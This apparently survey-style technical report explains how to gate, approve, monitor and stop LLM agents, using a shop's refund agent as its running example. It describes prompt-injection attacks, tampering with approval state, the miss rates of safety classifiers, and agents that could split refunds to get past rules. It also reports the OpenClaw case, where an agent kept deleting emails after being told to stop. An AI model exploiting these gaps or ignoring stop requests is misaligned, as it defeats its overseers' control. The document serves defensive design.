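Several research systems apply such rules to agents. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), AgentSpec checks each action against rules that developers can customize, and Progent limits an agent's tool privileges for each task. With task-specific privileges, the refund agent could answer a question about delivery times without access to `issue_refund`. The paper's own gate takes its constraints from the conversation and keeps state. If a customer asked for a new lamp instead of a refund, such a gate could record the request and block a later refund.

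Liu describes CaMeL, which separates the steps of a task from the data used in them. It works out the steps from the trusted user's request, so text the agent retrieves later can't add any. If an employee asks the agent to refund an order and email the customer, an instruction hidden in the customer's complaint can't add a payment to someone else. CaMeL also attaches permissions to individual values to restrict where the agent can send them. The separation is harder to apply when the agent has to read the complaint before deciding which steps to take.

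*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which can trace an action back through any number of earlier events, including those in other agents. For example, if one agent examines a photograph, another decides on the refund and a third pays it, a rule could require every payment to be traceable to an examined photograph. A gate with access only to the paying agent's history couldn't check this.

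#### ChainCaps

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, focus on data that passes through several tools. They cite a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving multiple tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications. Their system is an MCP proxy that gives every value a budget, which is the set of destinations the value may still reach. When tool *t* combines values *x_1* to *x_k* into a result *y*, the proxy calculates the new budget *B* like this:

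*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x_1*) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x_k*)

Pass(*t*) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that appear in every set. Suppose the refund agent may share information from a complaint with staff and the customer, and information from the delivery record with staff, the customer and the courier. A summary of both can go only to staff and the customer. If the agent tries to email the summary to the courier, the proxy blocks the call, even though the agent has permission to use the email tool.

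Each step can only remove allowed destinations, so no chain of tools can add one that a source lacked. The only exception is a single-use signed token that releases specific data for one specific request.

The proxy can't determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's next call, so it applies the combined restrictions of everything the model has read. As a result, reading one private complaint can block an unrelated message. Resetting the restrictions between tasks lowered the rate of wrong blocks on difficult legitimate scenarios from 45% to 20%. In a protocol without sessions, the proxy needs some other identifier to detect when a new task begins.

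Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, with three runs of each:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
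| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

All the models completed every legitimate task without ChainCaps, and adding it lowered completion rates by at most 4 percentage points. The tests used attacks chosen to combine tools, so the high success rates without protection don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. Most of the attacks that still succeeded with ChainCaps hid data in scripts or shell commands, or relied on instructions planted in text the agent read.

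These results depend on accurate manifests, which describe where each tool's data may go and what the tool can do. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and completed half the legitimate tasks.

The reported delay also varies with the setup. Jiang and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.13 ms per tool call. Liu ran ChainCaps on its own server software and found that it added 7 to 8 ms to a file copy, which is far less time than a model takes to respond.

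#### Effects on task success

Blocking an agent's actions usually lowers its success rate, but can also raise it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python checks on tool arguments and the state of a database. The tools in its benchmark accept some changes that break the policy, and a wrong change can make the rest of the task impossible. Blocking such a change gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In the shop, a gate could refuse a refund on the wrong order and explain why, so the agent could look up the right one.

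#### Agents that learn the rules

An agent that remembers earlier refusals could also use them to find a sequence of actions that passes every rule and still does what the shop wants to prevent. If the gate adds up refunds by order number, the agent might charge part of a large refund to another of the customer's orders. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around their gates like this, but call the assumption fragile. AI laboratories also use monitoring systems that review whole sequences of an agent's actions and can reveal patterns that no rule covers.

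## Pausing for a person's approval

A customer reports that a floor lamp from order 4452 arrived with a cracked base and asks for a full refund of 150 euros. The refund agent calls `issue_refund`, but the amount is above the agent's 100-euro limit, so an employee has to approve it before the server pays. The employee may answer in ten seconds or the next morning, and until then some program has to keep track of the unfinished call.

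### Keeping the call open

Before July 2026, a remote MCP server usually responded to the refund request with an SSE stream and used that stream to send the employee a question during the call. This question is called an elicitation in MCP. The function handling the refund then paused in the server instance's memory. The employee's answer arrived as a separate request and had to reach the same instance, because no other instance had the paused function.

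Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, describes how keeping a paused call in memory fails on a busy service. Proxies close streams that stay quiet for too long, and a software update or automatic scaling can shut down the instance that holds the call. MCP didn't require developers to do this, but many did. The design works well enough on an employee's laptop, where the person is sitting at the screen.

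### Ending the call and sending it again

The July revision replaced this with multi round-trip requests (MRTR), in which the server ends the first request and the client later sends another. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the floor lamp refund goes like this:

1. The client calls `issue_refund` with order 4452 and the amount, 150.
2. The server finds that the amount needs approval. It returns a result marked `input_required`, with a question for the employee and a string named `requestState`, and ends the response.
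3. The harness shows the employee the question: "Refund 150 euros on order 4452?"
4. When the employee answers, the client sends the same call again under a new request identifier, with the answer and the unchanged string attached.
5. Whichever instance receives this call checks the string and the answer, issues the refund and returns a result marked `complete`.

The string contains whatever the server needs to continue, so the server doesn't have to store anything between steps 2 and 4. The two designs compare as follows:

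| Event | Call kept open | MRTR |
|---|---|---|
| The employee takes a day | The stream and the instance both have to last all day | Nothing stays open, but the string may have expired |
| The server restarts | The paused call disappears and the agent has to start again | Another instance can continue if it has the key for checking the string |
| The connection drops while the employee is deciding | The client has to resume the stream and reach the same instance | There is no open connection to lose |
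| The connection drops after the employee has answered | The client can't tell whether the refund went out | The client can't tell whether the refund went out |

Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent needs permission to run a script that deletes a database table. The demonstration has only one server, so it shows the two independent requests but not a second instance taking over. The claim that a second instance could take over is supported only by a convincing argument from the design.

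Waiting a whole day is still awkward because the specification recommends a short expiry for the string. Caldeira's strings last five minutes. If an employee answered the next morning, the approval would have expired and they would have to answer again. For state that has to change while the client is away, Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, suggests keeping the details in the server's own storage and putting only a reference in the string. The shop could then record the pending refund in its database and let the employee decide on the staff page at any time. When the client returns, the server looks up the decision. Every instance needs access to that database, but the daily cap already requires a shared one.

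MRTR also requires the harness to keep the question and the string until the employee answers. If it loses them in a crash, the agent has to call again and the employee gets a second question. A server must not send a question to a client that hasn't declared support for it. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal in that case, so a harness without this feature couldn't issue the 150-euro refund. Since the protocol doesn't limit how often a server may send questions, both he and Caldeira advise developers to cap the number of rounds. The official Ruby library stops at eight when it handles such questions for older clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

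### What an approval has to be tied to

Because the string passes through the client, a dishonest or compromised client can alter it. Suppose it contains only `{"step": 1, "order": 4452, "amount": 150}` in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The client changes the step to 2, which the server treats as the employee's approval, and the server issues the refund even though no one has seen the question. Körbächer describes the same attack on a tool that deletes files, where the client also changes which file is deleted.

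To prevent this, the server can calculate a short code from the string and a secret key, a method called HMAC, and attach the code to the string. A client without the key can't produce the right code for an altered string. But an unaltered string can still turn up in the wrong place, so the server also has to put other facts inside it:

| What the server checks | What could happen otherwise | MCP rule |
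|---|---|---|
| The string is unaltered | The client skips the question | Required if the string affects authorization, access to resources or business logic |
| The same caller returns it | The courier's agent obtains the string and resumes the refund under its own login | Recommended |
| The tool and arguments match | The employee approves 150 euros and the client repeats the call with 1,500 | Recommended |
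| It hasn't expired | An approval from March pays out in June | Recommended |
| No one has used it before | One approval pays the customer 150 euros twice | Required, with a check on the server, if the operation may happen only once |

The check on the arguments matters more than its "recommended" status suggests. In MRTR, the client sends the order number and the amount again with the answer, and without this check nothing links the employee's "yes" to 150 euros. A server that met only the two requirements could issue a tamper-proof, single-use string and still accept it for a refund of any size. Caldeira's demonstration ties the string to the arguments and to a time, but he describes no single-use check, so a client could apparently run the same approved script twice within five minutes.

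Liu's test system implements all five checks. It marks the single-use number as used before it carries out the action. As long as the process keeps running, an error between the two steps wastes the approval but can't lead to a second refund.

Even with all five checks, the server can't verify that a person approved anything. The string proves that the server asked a question, but the client adds the answer, "yes", separately, and a faulty harness could add it without showing the question to anyone. Liu acknowledges this and assumes that the harness is honest. The "caller" in the table is whoever logged in to the tool server, which for the shop is the refund agent, not the employee.

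For larger sums, the shop should therefore have employees approve refunds on its staff page, under their own logins, and have the refund server read the decision from there. LangChain, which makes the widely used agent framework LangGraph, gives similar advice for companies with a separate approval system. When the agent resumes, the developer should treat the incoming answer only as a sign that the person has returned, and check that system for the decision. If someone changes the request, it needs a new approval.

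#### Approving the final action

An employee may also approve a plan before the agent has worked out the details. Suppose the agent asks, "May I refund the customer for the broken floor lamp?" and the employee says yes, thinking of 150 euros. The agent then adds 30 euros for shipping and sends 180.

Wu and colleagues address this with a set of rules called EBL-Core. It applies to what they call the execution boundary, the last point at which a system can still refuse an action before it takes effect. Only a complete action with all its values filled in can receive approval there. The decision is a function:

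Γ_K(*P*, *I*, *x*, *Ev*, *Ctx*, *t*) → (*d*, *r*, π)

Here *x* is the exact call, and *I* is a trusted record of what the user wanted. *K* is a basic policy that no later policy may weaken, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". *P* holds the everyday rules, such as the 100-euro limit. *Ev* is the evidence, including the employee's approval. *Ctx* is the current situation, such as the day's total, and *t* is the time. The function returns the decision *d*, a reason code *r* and a derivation π, which another program can check. If the approval is missing, expired or contradicted by other evidence, the function can't allow the refund.

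After a decision to allow the refund, the agent still needs a separate grant from the system to make it. The grant covers only that one call and ends when the agent uses it, when it expires or when someone revokes it. The researchers ran 100 trials in which one program tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and every trial ended in a valid state. These trials, like their test that a grant works only once, covered only their own small implementation for financial transfers. The researchers also say that EBL-Core can't establish whether the record *I* matches what the person wanted.

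### Checking again before the money moves

Suppose the shop has already refunded 240 euros when the agent asks to refund another 150 for the floor lamp. That would bring the total to 390, below the daily cap. While the employee is at lunch, the agent issues three more refunds of 60 euros each, and the total rises to 420. The employee then approves the lamp refund, which would take the total to 570.

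The server could avoid this by reserving the 150 euros when it asks for approval. That would bring the total to 390 euros, and the agent could issue only one more 60-euro refund before reaching the cap, even if the employee later said no. It makes more sense for the server to reserve the money just before it pays. If the cap no longer allows the refund, the server can refuse it and explain that the approval came too late for that day.

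Other facts can change during the wait too. A colleague may have settled the order by hand, or the shop may have revoked the agent's permission to issue refunds. Liu's system checks permissions again after the person answers and blocks the action if the permission has been withdrawn. LangChain likewise tells developers to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause.

### Saved checkpoints, and code that runs twice

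The harness also has to preserve the agent's state while it waits for an answer. In LangGraph, a developer writes an agent as a graph of steps, called nodes, and can pause it by calling `interrupt()`. Despite its name, this function creates a pause the developer has planned, not a stop signal from outside. LangGraph saves the graph's state as a checkpoint under a thread identifier and waits indefinitely. When the employee answers, the program passes the answer and the same identifier to LangGraph, which loads the checkpoint. The checkpoint has to be stored in a database, not just in memory, for the approval to survive a crash of the harness.

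A checkpoint doesn't record the exact line where the program stopped. LangGraph runs the whole node again from its beginning, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of pausing. Anything the node did before the pause therefore happens again. Suppose the shop's developer writes a node with these steps:

1. Send the customer a 10-euro voucher as an apology.
2. Call `interrupt()` to ask the employee about the refund.
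3. Issue the refund.

The customer gets one voucher when the node first runs and another when the employee answers. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the pause, move them to a separate node, or make them safe to repeat. In the LangChain forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers complain that splitting nodes in two feels like needless formality. They found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a node after an error, so it can't reliably prevent a second voucher.

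Two other mistakes can undermine the approval itself. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the mechanism programs use to report errors. If the developer's code around the call catches every error, LangGraph never receives the exception, so the program doesn't pause and may issue the refund. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within the node. If a node has a question about a refund and then one about a replacement lamp, but skips the refund question when it runs again, LangGraph uses the employee's "yes" to the refund as the answer about the lamp.

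Other systems commonly rerun the code too. According to CloudWeGo's manual *Eino*, the agent framework of that name also reruns the paused node, with an empty input unless the developer has saved the original. A tool server that uses MRTR has the same problem, because its handler starts from the beginning when the client repeats the call. If the refund server emailed the customer before asking for approval, it would email them again after the approver answered.

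A saved checkpoint in the harness also can't replace the server's checks on the returned string. The checkpoint lets the agent resume where it paused, but it gives the server no basis for trusting what the harness saved.

### Waiting states between agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company. Each task has a state, and two of the states, `INPUT_REQUIRED` and `AUTH_REQUIRED`, mean that the task has paused (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent to file a damage claim, the courier's agent might pause the task in `INPUT_REQUIRED` to ask for a photograph of the lamp.

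By default, the shop's request stays open until the task finishes or pauses. After that, the shop's agent can poll for the task's state, follow a stream or register a webhook. Ghumare warns that webhook messages may arrive more than once, so the shop's program should check that it hasn't already shown the employee a question before showing it. Some frameworks handle the pause for the developer. AG2's *Advanced* documentation describes a client that calls a function to ask the person the question, then continues the task with the reply.

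`AUTH_REQUIRED` is less clearly defined. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation says that the task needs authentication, which means proving who someone is. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes it as a request for authorization, which can pass along a chain of agents until it reaches someone able to decide. The two readings could lead to different results, because an employee who logs in hasn't necessarily agreed to a payment. AGNTCY points out that A2A leaves open, by design, what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone can revoke it. The shop and the courier would have to agree on those terms themselves. AGNTCY has an interest in this gap because it develops identity tools for agents.

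### How people answer approval prompts

All these checks depend on the employee reading the question. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

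Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model decides whether each action may proceed. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the figures don't show how a shop employee, especially one who has to answer for the decision, would treat a single 150-euro refund.

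Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a language model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

#### What the classifier misses

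Auto mode uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower check to reconsider the flagged ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, the full system missed 5.7%.

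In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover a similar one later. If a person approves a 150-euro refund for a floor lamp in the morning, the agent still needs approval for another 150-euro refund in the afternoon.

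The model that makes these decisions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action. An employee could be persuaded in the same way, so the refund server, rather than the agent, should write the approval question, using the order number and amount it has checked. Any of the agent's reasons shown on the screen should be clearly separate from the question.

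Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, the program ends. These limits also restrict how often an agent can try different versions of an action until one gets through.

### Fewer prompts or a prompt for every action

When a program requests approval for every action, many people turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. Requesting approval every time can therefore lead to less review than requesting it rarely.

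People push back when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The rejected plans suggest that people read plans, but they don't show that people are good at spotting danger in them, because some of the rejections were probably matters of taste.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic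 sells Claude Code, so it benefits from that conclusion. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, its model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If that is roughly right, asking for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt people far less often than asking before every action.

The argument for asking every time is that any method of choosing which actions to ask about will sometimes choose wrongly. A person who carefully examines each action can catch what a classifier misses, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who does this. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A person who reviews every step may also notice a suspicious series of small refunds, each below the limit. And when an agent is new, the shop has no record to help it decide which of the agent's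 actions are safe.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests of Anthropic's claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

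For the refund agent, fewer prompts seem better. If the agent handles eight complaints a day with a lookup, a preview and a refund for each, asking about every call would produce 24 prompts, 16 of them for calls that change nothing. The shop can leave small refunds to its fixed rules and ask an employee only about larger ones. It could also require approval for every refund during a new agent's first weeks. To check whether employees read the prompts, the shop could copy Anthropic's method and occasionally show them a test refund that they should refuse and that pays nothing if approved.

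The way experienced programmers supervise agents may not work for agents that issue refunds. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A programmer can let the agent work, then check the result and undo a bad change, but an employee who notices a wrong refund a minute later may have to ask the customer to send the money back.

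## Stopping an agent that is running

Suppose an employee notices that the refund agent is refunding customers who only asked when their lamps would arrive. Each refund is below 100 euros, so none needs approval, and more customers are waiting. The employee presses a "stop" button in the shop's staff program. How many more refunds the agent issues depends on what the button controls.

### What a stop can end

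A stop can act on the model's output, the harness's loop, a single tool call, a background task or the agent's credentials. In each case, something else may carry on:

| What the stop ends | How it works | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The harness closes the stream from the model provider | Tool calls already sent, and the loop if the harness queries the model again |
| The harness's loop | The harness obeys a stop signal, or the operating system ends its process | Calls that have reached a tool server, background tasks, and sub-agents in other processes |
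| One tool call | The client cancels the request at the tool server | The agent, which may make the same call again |
| A background task | The client cancels the task by its identifier | The agent and its other tasks |
| The agent's credentials | The shop revokes a token or a payment key | The agent, and payments the provider has already accepted |

If the employee stops the model while it is still writing a call to `issue_refund`, the harness never receives a complete call, so no refund is issued. Once the harness has the complete call, stopping the model's text no longer prevents the refund.

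Stopping an agent usually means stopping the harness's loop, because this prevents later actions such as refunds. In cooperative cancellation, the harness checks for a stop signal between steps and stops if it finds one, which works only if the harness is still running properly. The operating system can end the harness's process even if the harness has frozen, but then the harness can't cancel the calls it has sent or record which ones were unfinished.

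Software that restarts crashed programs may also restart an agent that was stopped on purpose. In Anthropic's design for hosted agents, a new harness resumes from the event log, so a team with a similar design should also record the stop in the log. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat programs, has a mode in which a new message aborts the work in progress. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, work aborted this way doesn't resume when the program recovers from a restart.

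An agent can start a command in the background and then wait for its result. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that interrupting this wait leaves the command running. To end the command, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill it, which is little help if the agent is misbehaving.

### Cancelling a tool call in MCP

Once an agent's refund call has reached the refund server, the harness can only ask the server to stop it. Under the Model Context Protocol, how the harness's client asks depends on the connection. Over stdio, all requests share one pipe, so the client sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason such as "wrong customer". Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream for that request, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation.

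Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* says the server should then stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. The server may ignore the message if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. For example, a refund server that has passed 60 euros to the payment provider may be unable to get the money back. The rules give the client no way to find out beforehand which requests the server can cancel.

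After a cancellation, the employee may not find out whether the refund was paid. If the server stops in time, it sends nothing. If it had already paid, its result may arrive after the cancellation, but the client should ignore it. Over HTTP, the client has closed the stream and can't receive the result. The harness's log may therefore look the same whether or not the refund was paid, so the shop has to check the payment provider's records. On stdio, the harness could log late responses before discarding them.

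A closed stream is also ambiguous, because a lost Wi-Fi connection can produce the same signal as an employee pressing "stop". A network fault can therefore stop a refund that nobody meant to cancel. Model Context Protocol has removed stream resumption, so the client can't reconnect to the same response. The protocol recommends that both sides log the reasons for cancellations, but a closed stream doesn't include a reason that the server could log.

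The stop signal can also be lost on the way to the refund server if a gateway keeps its own connection to the server open after the client disconnects. Some server programs detect a closed connection only when they next try to write to it, which may be after the payment has gone out. The shop can test for both faults by closing the connection halfway through a slow test refund and checking whether the payment still goes out.

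Timeouts use the same mechanism. The client should set a time limit for every request and cancel the request when the limit passes. It may restart the clock whenever the server reports progress, but it should also enforce a maximum total time, because a faulty server could otherwise report progress forever. If the limit is five seconds and the payment provider needs six, the harness may cancel the request for a refund that the customer still receives a second later.

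The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to programs such as code editors. Its *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026) describes an optional message, `$/cancel_request`, with which either side can ask the other to cancel a request. The other side can answer with a valid partial result or a standard "request cancelled" error. The user's program can show this reply, which makes the outcome clearer, but the connection has to stay open after the stop to receive it.

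### Background tasks without a list

Some tool calls take too long for the client to keep a request open. Suppose the agent asks the refund server to refund the eight buyers of a recalled lamp, and the payment provider needs a minute for each. The extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets the server reply with a task identifier and do the work in the background. The client then checks on the task with `tasks/get`.

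If the client has declared support for tasks, the server alone decides whether to run a call as a task. A developer who assumes that every call is finished when its response arrives may therefore build a stop button that doesn't stop background tasks.

To stop a task, the client has to send `tasks/cancel`. Closing the response stream doesn't stop it, because the original request ended when the server returned the task's identifier. The server replies to `tasks/cancel` with an empty acknowledgement, which confirms only that it received the cancellation request. Under the extension, cancellation is cooperative, and a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be `working` after the acknowledgement and may even end as `completed`.

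In the November 2025 version, cancelling a task returned its final state. The maintainers dropped this because a separate program often decides later whether to stop the work, so the client could usually get the same information from its next `tasks/get`. The client may now delete its stored data about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. Deleting it then is reasonable for a weather report, but for refunds the harness should keep checking until the task is `cancelled`, `completed` or `failed`. Until then, the employee's screen should show "stop requested" rather than "stopped".

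A client needs a task's identifier to cancel it, and can no longer look that identifier up by asking the server for a list of tasks. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers removed `tasks/list` because many servers can't reliably determine which tasks belong to which caller. Servers could once group tasks by session, but the maintainers removed sessions too. On a server that can't separate its callers, a list could show one caller another caller's tasks. Some servers also let anyone who has a task's identifier use the task, so the first caller could then read the other's results or cancel its work.

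The harness therefore has to keep its own list of task identifiers. The extension recommends that clients store these durably so that they can resume checking tasks after a crash. The harness also needs the list to stop tasks, because a client can't cancel a task through the protocol without its identifier. A client can end up without the identifier if the harness crashes before saving it, or if the connection breaks after the server creates the task but before the response arrives. The server has to create the task before it sends the response.

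Each task also has a lifetime, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete its record. But the lifetime can be unlimited, and the extension doesn't require the server to stop the work when a lifetime ends. The shop's staff page should show every task running on the shop's own refund server and let an employee cancel them without the harness's list.

OpenClaw has a broader stop that doesn't depend on identifiers. When a person stops a whole session, the program first cancels the queued work that person is allowed to cancel, then aborts the active run. If it aborted the run first, the next piece of queued work could start. The refund agent needs the same order, because if a stop ended only the current complaint, the harness could take the next one from the queue. MCP's Tasks extension has no command that cancels everything a client has started.

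### Stop messages on an open channel

A persistent channel lets a program send a stop without setting up a new connection, but the stop has no effect until the receiving program reads it. Suppose the refund server handles one message at a time over stdio. It reads the refund call, contacts the payment provider and waits three seconds for the answer. A cancellation that arrives after half a second stays in the pipe until the refund is complete, and by then the server may ignore it.

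To avoid this, the developer has to let one part of the server read messages while another part works. The working part must also check for a stop request at points where it can still cancel the work, such as just before it contacts the payment provider. An HTTP server needs similar code to detect a closed connection while it works.

Earlier messages can also delay a stop, because a WebSocket delivers messages in order. If a 20-megabyte photograph is ahead of the stop on a connection that carries 10 megabits a second, the stop waits 16 seconds. The developer can split large files into smaller messages or send stops over a separate connection.

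A stop sent as a separate HTTP request can reach a free worker even if another worker is busy with the refund, but the load balancer may send it to an instance that isn't doing the work. An MCP client that cancels a task over HTTP must therefore put the task's identifier in the `Mcp-Name` header, so that the load balancer can route the request to the right instance. If the instances keep their tasks in a shared database, any of them can record the stop, but the instance doing the work still has to check for it.

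### A stop typed into the chat

People often try to stop an agent by typing a message, the same way they give it work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her emails and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The Fortune article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one.

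Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, and her instruction got lost.

Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it.

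The case rests largely on Yue's own account. Fortune and Krebs on Security (2026) relied on her posts, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real. It is also unclear how much the agent deleted. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

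There is better evidence for why the messages might have failed. The harness probably already had a working stop mechanism, but it recognised only certain exact phrases and treated Yue's messages as ordinary text. PC Gamer quotes another user telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and notes that she never sent that word alone. In a release just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop. The current list also contains "stop don't do anything".

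A longer list of phrases solves only part of the problem, because OpenClaw still requires the message to contain nothing but the phrase and punctuation. It would probably treat "stop, she only asked about delivery" as ordinary text. Looser matching would cause false alarms, for example when a customer writes "please stop sending me advertisements".

OpenClaw's current documentation, which may not match the version Yue used, describes what happens to an ordinary message that arrives while the agent is working. By default, the harness holds the message until it reaches a point where it can pass it to the model. Suppose the model has asked for four refunds in one reply:

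- If the harness issues the refunds one after another, it finishes the current one, skips the rest and then gives the model the employee's message.
- If it issues them in parallel, all four go out before the model receives the message.

In both cases, the model then decides what to do next and may continue. OpenClaw also has settings that hold new messages until the whole run has ended, so a typed request to stop would arrive too late to interrupt it.

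OpenClaw warns that a stop request in ordinary words "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Commands such as `/stop` use a separate path that acts on the run directly and reports the outcome. The shop should give its employees a button that uses such a path, and make sure it works while the model or a tool is busy. The path also needs to check who sent the command, or a customer could shut down the refund agent by typing `/stop` into a complaint.

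### How many refunds go out first

The shop can estimate the number of wrong refunds with a simple formula:

*N* = *r*(*d_1* + *d_2* + *d_3*) + *c*

Here *N* is the number of wrong refunds the shop pays after the trouble starts, and *r* is the number it pays per second. The delays are the time until someone notices the trouble (*d_1*), the time the stop takes to reach the harness (*d_2*) and the time until the harness checks for it (*d_3*). The last term, *c*, is the number of calls on their way to the payment provider when the harness stops the agent.

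Suppose the shop has switched off the daily cap and the agent pays one wrong refund every two seconds, so *r* is 0.5. The employee notices after 20 seconds, the stop takes 2 seconds to arrive, and three calls are in flight. If the harness checks for a stop before every call, no further call can go out after the stop arrives, so *d_3* counts as zero:

*N* = 0.5 × (20 + 2 + 0) + 3 = 14

At 60 euros each, the shop loses 840 euros. If the harness checks only every 30 seconds, the stop may have to wait that long:

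*N* = 0.5 × (20 + 2 + 30) + 3 = 29

That would cost 1,740 euros. The cap alone would have allowed only eight refunds, or 480 euros, even if nobody had noticed anything.

Changing one value at a time shows where an improvement would help most:

| Situation | Wrong refunds | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Harness checks before every call | 14 | 840 |
| The same, but the stop arrives instantly | 13 | 780 |
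| The same, but the server cancels all three calls in flight | 11 | 660 |
| The same, but the employee notices after 10 seconds | 9 | 540 |
| The same, but the employee notices after 10 minutes | 304 | 18,240 |
| Harness checks every 30 seconds | up to 29 | up to 1,740 |

A faster connection prevents only one refund in this example, so the choice between a persistent channel and separate requests matters much less than how often the harness checks for a stop. How long someone takes to notice the problem can matter most, especially at night. The shop can shorten that time with an automatic alert that fires when, for instance, the agent issues three refunds within ten seconds.

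The shop can also lower *r*. A limit of one refund a minute would hardly slow down an agent that handles eight complaints a day, and an employee who noticed a problem after 20 seconds could usually prevent the second wrong refund.

The formula assumes that the stop works. In Yue's case, *d_3* had no upper limit if the harness never recognised her messages. The cap doesn't depend on a stop, but it still allows a refund within the limit to go to the wrong customer. The shop needs a stop for mistakes that none of its rules cover.

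### Revoking credentials

If the harness doesn't respond to a stop, the shop can revoke the agent's credentials. This doesn't depend on the harness, because the refund server or the payment provider rejects the calls. The agent may keep running, though, and promise customers refunds that it can no longer issue.

How soon revocation takes effect depends on how the refund server checks the agent's token. If the server checks the token with the authorization server on every call, it can refuse the next refund. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, it keeps accepting the token until it expires. With ten minutes left and no daily cap, an agent that pays one refund every two seconds could pay another 300, worth 18,000 euros.

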